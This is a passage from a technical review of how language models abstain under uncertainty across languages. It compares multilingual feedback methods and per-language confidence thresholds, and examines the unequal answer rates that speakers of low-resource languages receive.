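Some other explanations would weaken the conclusion about comprehension. Reasoning in English could improve understanding too, because the model can translate the question first. It could also raise accuracy and so reduce the number of lucky guesses. On a four-option test, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% raises the highest possible AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89, even if the model's confidence scores are no better at identifying guesses.

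A direct check would be to give the model a professional English translation of each question and let it reason in English again. If the confidence scores improved further, the model must have misunderstood some of the original questions. Confident misreadings would be the most harmful kind of failure. For example, a model that takes *saa moja* to mean one o'clock can give a wrong answer with high confidence even if its reasoning in English is flawless.

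Translating a question into English also doesn't give a model local knowledge it lacks. *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning questions written in several languages, found that translation into English improved answers in mathematics but made almost no difference on average to answers about culture. A model could still detect that it lacks the cultural knowledge and abstain, but the test measured only accuracy.

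### Consulting other languages before abstaining

Instead of relying on English alone, a system can consult several languages and abstain if the results cast doubt on its answer. Feng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called *multilingual feedback*:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a paragraph of feedback on the answer in each of three languages related to that of the question.
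3. It reads the feedback and judges whether the answer is true or false. If it chooses "false", the system abstains.

The researchers chose the languages by similarity in grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. On knowledge questions in low-resource languages, GPT-4's abstain accuracy rose from 62.1% with the best existing method to 67.8%, a relative gain of 9.2% and the largest in the study. Feedback in English reached only 61.7%. This doesn't directly contradict the success of English reasoning in the 2026 study, which used different models and let them reason before answering.

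*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) uses a translation system to put a question and its options into six languages. The model answers each version, and the system translates the answers back. *MKA* then picks the answer most similar to the others, calculates confidence from how well the answers agree, and abstains if that confidence is below a cutoff.

The best score rose by 71% in Bengali, 20% in Swahili and 16% in English, but fell by 25% in Yoruba and 12% in Japanese. Duwal suggests that poor machine translation explains the Yoruba result. If so, the method fails for languages that translation systems handle badly, and speakers of those languages may need it most.

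The large Bengali gain is also less certain than it looks. The best score without the method, 24.5%, came from Qwen 2.5 7B, while the best score with it, 42.0%, came from the much larger Gemma 2 27B. Each score is based on only 200 questions, so the margin of error is 6 or 7 points.

The score favours abstention when accuracy is very low. It is the combined share of correct answers and justified abstentions, multiplied by the share of questions answered. A model that is right 24.5% of the time could raise its score to 27.9% by declining 26% of questions at random.

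Consulting more languages can also bring in bad advice. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, try to use feedback only when it makes enough difference. The model judges its answer three times without feedback, then three times with feedback in each language. Let $D$ be the distribution of the judgments without feedback, $D_i$ the distribution with feedback in language $i$, and $D_0$ a coin toss. The method compares

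$$\text{direct effect}=\mathrm{JSD}(D,D_0),\qquad \text{feedback effect}_i=\mathrm{JSD}(D_i,D)$$

where $\mathrm{JSD}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. If the direct effect is at least as large as the feedback effect in every language, the system ignores the feedback and takes a majority vote of the judgments made without it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote of all the judgments made with feedback.

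For example, suppose all three judgments without feedback are "true" and all three with Telugu feedback are "false". The method smooths small samples, so it treats these results as 73% and 27% probabilities of "true". The direct effect is about 0.03 and the feedback effect about 0.11, so the system uses the feedback. If the Telugu judgments were also all "true", the feedback effect would be zero.

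The procedure's gains over multilingual feedback were small. With GPT-4o, abstain accuracy across all the languages tested rose from 72.5% to 73.8% on knowledge questions and from 73.0% to 75.4% on common-sense questions. With ChatGPT, a simpler method did slightly better on common-sense questions, at 59.5% compared with 58.3%. With three feedback languages, the procedure takes 22 model calls per question, while multilingual feedback takes 5.

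### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would distinguish a weak confidence signal from low accuracy, poor comprehension and an unsuitable probe. Researchers could choose about a dozen languages with very different amounts of text, from Swahili down to languages that barely appear online. Native speakers would write about 1,000 questions and answers in each language, keeping the questions open-ended so that lucky guesses are rare. Professional translators would then translate every question into English.

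A leading model would answer each question in four conditions, with the question and the reasoning each in either the original language or English. Changing the question's language while keeping the reasoning in English would show how much poor comprehension degrades the confidence scores. Changing the reasoning language while keeping the question in the original language would show how much poor generation degrades them.

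The model's developer would also train one probe in English and one in each low-resource language, then test them on new questions. For a fair comparison, the English test questions would have to be hard enough that the model was equally accurate in both languages. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.75 would be about 0.03.

Researchers would have to calculate AUROC separately for each language to see whether a confidence score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within that language. If a model is right 90% of the time in one language and 50% in another, a score that only identifies the language has an AUROC of 0.74 on a pool with equal numbers of questions from each, but 0.5 within either language.

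If even the probes trained in each language did worse as text became scarcer, at equal accuracy, the uncertainty signal would be weakening with the training data, and developers would need more text in those languages before they could rely on abstention. If those probes kept working but a probe trained in English failed, a few hundred labelled answers per language might be enough to recover the signal. If the English probe also worked, developers could use it in languages without labelled answers, though they would still need some to set a threshold with a known error rate.

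## Whether abstention serves all users equally

Abstention lowers the error rate among the answers a system gives, but the people the system turns away may be those left out of its training data. Critics argue that turning them away adds a second disadvantage to the first. Defenders reply that a refusal does less harm than a confident error. Which side is right depends on how much harm an error does and on what happens to people after a refusal.

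### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this question in October 2026. They drew 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of English commands to a voice assistant with translations into 50 other languages. They sent all 51 versions of each request to three commercial interfaces: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each interface gave a probability to each of 59 possible purposes of the request, described in English. A request counted as answered if the top probability was at least 0.9, and as passed to a person otherwise. They fixed the sample, the threshold and the main measure in writing before sending any requests.

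A lower answer rate in Swahili could simply reflect lower accuracy. The main measure therefore uses only the requests $B_L$ that an interface classified correctly in both English and language $L$. With $H(u)=1$ if the system answers that version of request $u$ and 0 if it doesn't, the gap for language $L$ is

$$d_L=\frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{u\in B_L}\big(H_{\text{en}}(u)-H_L(u)\big)$$

If the system answers 80 of 100 such requests in English and 60 in Swahili, the gap for Swahili is 20 points. Averaged over the 50 languages, the gap was 11.2 points for gpt-6-luna, 11.7 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 8.6 for Perplexity Decider. All three systems answered a larger share of requests in English than in any of the 50 languages. For gpt-6-luna, the gap ranged from 2 points for Japanese to 37 for Javanese.

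| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Answer rate, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Answer rate, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| English requests classified correctly but passed to a person | 22% | 16% | 13% |
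| Swahili requests classified correctly but passed to a person | 32% | 33% | 24% |

The answers that passed the threshold were rarely wrong in any language. Much of the inequality came from correct answers that the system withheld, and their share follows from three other numbers:

$$P(\text{correct but withheld})=\text{accuracy}-\text{answer rate}\times(1-\text{selective error})$$

For Swahili on gpt-6-luna, this is 66% − 36% × 0.942, or about 32%.

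Differences in accuracy explain only part of the inequality. English leads in answer rate by about 11, 14 and 11 points on the three interfaces when the results for each language are averaged. Yao and colleagues recalculated the answer rates as if 75% of the answers in every language were correct, and English still led by 8.5, 9.0 and 6.9 points.

### Why a calibration check missed the gap

On gpt-6-luna, answer rates were up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English. A developer who checked only calibration would not have noticed, because no language's expected calibration error differed from that of English by more than 1.8 points.

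This can happen because calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, not how many answers exceed a given threshold. Suppose that in one language a model gives 60% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, and that in another it gives every answer 0.79. If these scores all match the model's accuracy at each confidence level, the model is perfectly calibrated and 79% accurate in both languages. If it abstains below a confidence of 0.9, it answers 60% of requests in the first language and none in the second.

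For the other two interfaces, calibration was detectably worse than in English in only 1 and 6 of the 50 languages, but the answer rate was detectably lower in 44 and 47. Yao and colleagues recommend that evaluations report each language's answer rate at the threshold actually used.

### A separate threshold for each language

Giving each language its own threshold, set for the same error rate, works well against unequal errors. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) sorted news articles in 16 African languages by topic, using a simple classifier based on words and short strings of letters. A shared threshold met their 90% reliability target on average, but only 79.5% of the accepted Somali labels were correct. A separate Somali threshold raised that to 94.4%.

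However, the separate threshold fixed the errors by sending many more Somali articles to people, 42.9% compared with 9.5% before.

Yao and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They used half of the requests to set each language's threshold for a selective error of 5%, then applied the thresholds to the other half. English's lead in answer rate grew to between 17 and 19 percentage points. On gpt-6-luna, many languages needed a threshold stricter than 0.9 to reach the 5% target, so their answer rates fell. On the other two interfaces, errors in English were already below 5%, so English gained most from the looser thresholds the target allowed.

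Equal error rates and equal answer rates conflict whenever a model is more accurate in one language than in another, or its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better in one. The conflict was severe in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average. If its confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 51%, so inaccurate answers and poor ranking each caused about half of the loss.

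Recalibration cut the average calibration error in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but the answer rate stayed at 7.5% because adjusting the scores upward or downward didn't change their order. These models were half as accurate in the African languages as in English. The leading models of 2026 have a much smaller accuracy gap, so they should be able to answer far more than 7.6%.

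Setting a separate threshold for each language also requires labelled requests. Languages with low answer rates need the most, because only answered requests count towards certifying an error rate. With 500 labelled requests per language, Yao and colleagues could certify a 5% error limit on Perplexity Decider for English in every random split of the data, but for Khmer in only 12% of splits.

Conformal prediction, which lists the plausible answers and lets the system act when the list has a single entry, produced the same trade-off. On gpt-6-luna, using a separate threshold for each language made the lists reliable in every language but widened English's lead over the lowest language from 30 to 51 points. Part of that increase came from the interface rounding its probabilities to two decimals. With another way of building the lists, the lead grew only to 35 points.

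The conflict also arises when questions are grouped by subject and difficulty. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set error limits for such groups. In their two main tests, this lowered the answer rate by 22 and 37 percentage points compared with a single limit for all questions.

### Translating the request first

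A developer can instead translate every request into English before classifying it. Yao and colleagues did this with a small OpenAI model, and the gap at the 0.9 threshold nearly disappeared.

| English's lead, in points | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests correct in both languages, threshold 0.9 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| The same, after translation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
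| Answer rate, separate thresholds for 5% error | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, after translation | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

On gpt-6-luna, the answer rate rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese. In Khmer it rose only from 32% to 45%, which left Khmer with the lowest rate of any language. Some of the extra answers were wrong, and selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. When every language had to meet the same 5% error target, English kept a clear lead.

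The test may favour translation, because the MASSIVE requests were originally written in English and translating them back could recover the original wording. This happened in 18% of the translations. The improvement was about as large when those translations were excluded, so recovered wording explains little of it.

Poor translation is a larger worry. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial interface, Jev, on sentiment and emotion in regional languages of Indonesia. Replacing Buginese sentences with their human-written Indonesian originals raised accuracy by 37 points, but machine translation into Indonesian raised it by only 12. Machine translation lowered accuracy in 6 of the 13 cases tested, mostly in languages that Jev already handled well. A developer should therefore measure its effect separately in each language.

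### Training on every language

Yao and colleagues also tested a developer's classifier trained on MASSIVE examples in all 51 languages. Its average gap was only 1.8 points, but the classifier was overconfident and answered 91% of English requests, so almost every correct answer passed the threshold in any language. Its highest error rate was 13.9% of answers, in Khmer, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial interfaces. The classifier also differs from those interfaces in size and design, so the comparison can't show how much of the smaller gap came from training on every language.

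In a smaller test with 150 requests per language, translating the instructions and the 59 descriptions instead of the requests widened the gap on gpt-6-luna from 8 to 18 points and made no detectable difference on the other two interfaces.

### Requests first written in African languages

English might have an advantage in MASSIVE because translated requests sound less natural than originals. To test this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves, along with human translations into English.

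| | Answer rate, original | Answer rate, English translation | Gap on requests correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 41% | 75% | 28.5 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 33% | 80% | 33.4 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 48% | 84% | 25.0 points |

The English version now had the disadvantage of being the translation, and it still passed the threshold far more often, so unnatural wording can't be the main cause of the gap. The sample has only 31 to 40 requests per language, which is enough to show the direction of the gap across the whole group but not to rank the languages.

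### Tasks on which errors are unequal too

The low error rates in this study may not hold for harder tasks or free-text answers, because voice commands are short and the interfaces only had to choose from a fixed list. When Yao and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna whether one sentence follows from another, it answered 68% of the English questions at the 0.9 threshold and got 11% of those wrong. In Urdu it answered 47% and got 29% of those wrong, so Urdu speakers would get fewer answers and less accurate ones.

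In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models of the same type on 17 tasks in 14 languages. Outside English, confidence fell only half as much as accuracy. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, twice the error rate.

Abstention can widen such differences even within one language. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue makes models less accurate on some group. For example, models tend to treat a word such as "not" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other, and they make more errors on pairs where the word appears without a contradiction. When a model answered only the half of the sentence pairs it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the group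 with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% in the next-lowest, so the difference between the two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

In a collection of photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group actually fell as the threshold rose. Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $m$, accuracy among the answered cases is

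$$\frac{P(m\ge\tau)}{P(m\ge\tau)+P(m\le-\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 and on −0.25. Without abstention, accuracy is 84% in the first group and 40% in the second. A threshold of 1 raises accuracy to 96% in the first group but lowers it to 32% in the second, because most of the model's confident answers there are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this kind, a higher threshold raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

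Abstention did no such harm with the voice commands. In Swahili, gpt-6-luna misclassified 34% of all requests but only 5.8% of those it answered. The remedy that Jones and colleagues tested is still relevant to languages. They trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, and abstention then raised accuracy in every group. The method requires knowing each training example's group, which is usually easier when groups are defined by language than when they are defined by hidden clues.

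### A refusal compared with an error

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that PQ learning, their method for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, can exclude some groups more than others. They give the example of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which other researchers had found to be highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. Rejecting unfamiliar faces would reduce errors, but it would mostly turn away dark-skinned people. They advise developers in such cases to collect more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or not to use machine learning at all.

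Abstention prevents more errors for the people a model serves worst, which supports the reply that a refusal is better than a confident error. Per 1,000 requests, the 0.9 threshold on gpt-6-luna stopped about 190 errors in English and 319 in Swahili, but it also withheld about 220 correct answers in English and 321 in Swahili.

By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the threshold is worthwhile in Swahili if an abstention does less than about half as much harm as an error, because 319 of the 640 refusals prevented an error. In English the limit is about 46%. The threshold is therefore about equally justified in both languages, provided that an abstention does the same harm to speakers of each.

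Abstention may not serve all users equally in practice. The next table sets the loss from an error at 1 and assumes that the loss from an abstention is 0.1 when someone who knows the language takes the case promptly, and 0.8 when nobody does.

| Total cost per 1,000 requests | English, person available | Swahili, person available | Swahili, nobody available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 220 | 340 | 340 |
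| Abstain below 0.9 | 71 | 85 | 533 |

When a Swahili-speaking person is available, abstention helps both groups greatly and leaves them almost equally well off. If nobody is available, Swahili speakers are worse off with abstention than with no threshold. The figure of 0.8 suits a request to play music, because a refusal is nearly as useless as the wrong song. A wrong pesticide dose may destroy a whole crop, so refusing could be right even if the farmer then has to travel to find an adviser.

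Refusal is also clearly better when a model can't read the language. Vangala and Vangala applied a shared threshold to tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which their classifier had never seen in training. It labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Separate thresholds sent at least 95% of the tweets to people, which prevents the errors but leaves speakers of these languages with almost no automatic service. Vangala and Vangala treat such a high abstention rate as a reason to collect training data, not to lower the standard.

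### Who takes the declined cases

A developer who plans to send declined cases to people needs to hire by language. Suppose a service using gpt-6-luna receives 5,000 English and 5,000 Swahili requests a day. At the rates in the study, it would pass 2,050 English and 3,200 Swahili requests to people. If the company hired enough staff for all 5,250 cases but split them equally between English and Swahili speakers, the Swahili queue would grow by 575 cases a day while the English speakers had time to spare. Yao and colleagues did not measure waiting times or whether people resolved the cases, so the gap's effect on users is unknown.

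When software abstains, it leaves the decision to a person, whose unaided judgment isn't always better. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines software that helps officials decide on loans and assess the risk of reoffending. If the software hides its uncertain predictions, people from under-represented groups more often face slower decisions that depend on which official handles the case. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom, even though the uncertainty threshold is formally the same for everyone. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning, which they consider easier to defend legally, but they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions.

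Giving people more information can also help them unequally. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions with the help of conformal lists of likely answers. The lists raised accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and making them equally reliable for every group widened the difference.

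Where no suitable person is available, a second model can take some of the cases. Fadli and colleagues passed the 30% of emotion labels about which Jev was least confident to a small model trained on the regional languages. Because the two models made different errors, the combination reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for Jev alone and 0.65 for the small model alone. But someone first had to label about 3,000 training sentences in each language.

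For simple commands, the user can be the person who knows the language. An assistant could ask in Swahili, "Do you want to know the time?" instead of refusing. About half of the Swahili requests that gpt-6-luna's threshold stopped had the right label, so a "yes" from the user would settle those without any staff. This doesn't work for the pesticide dose, because a farmer who has to ask for the dose can't confirm that the answer is right.
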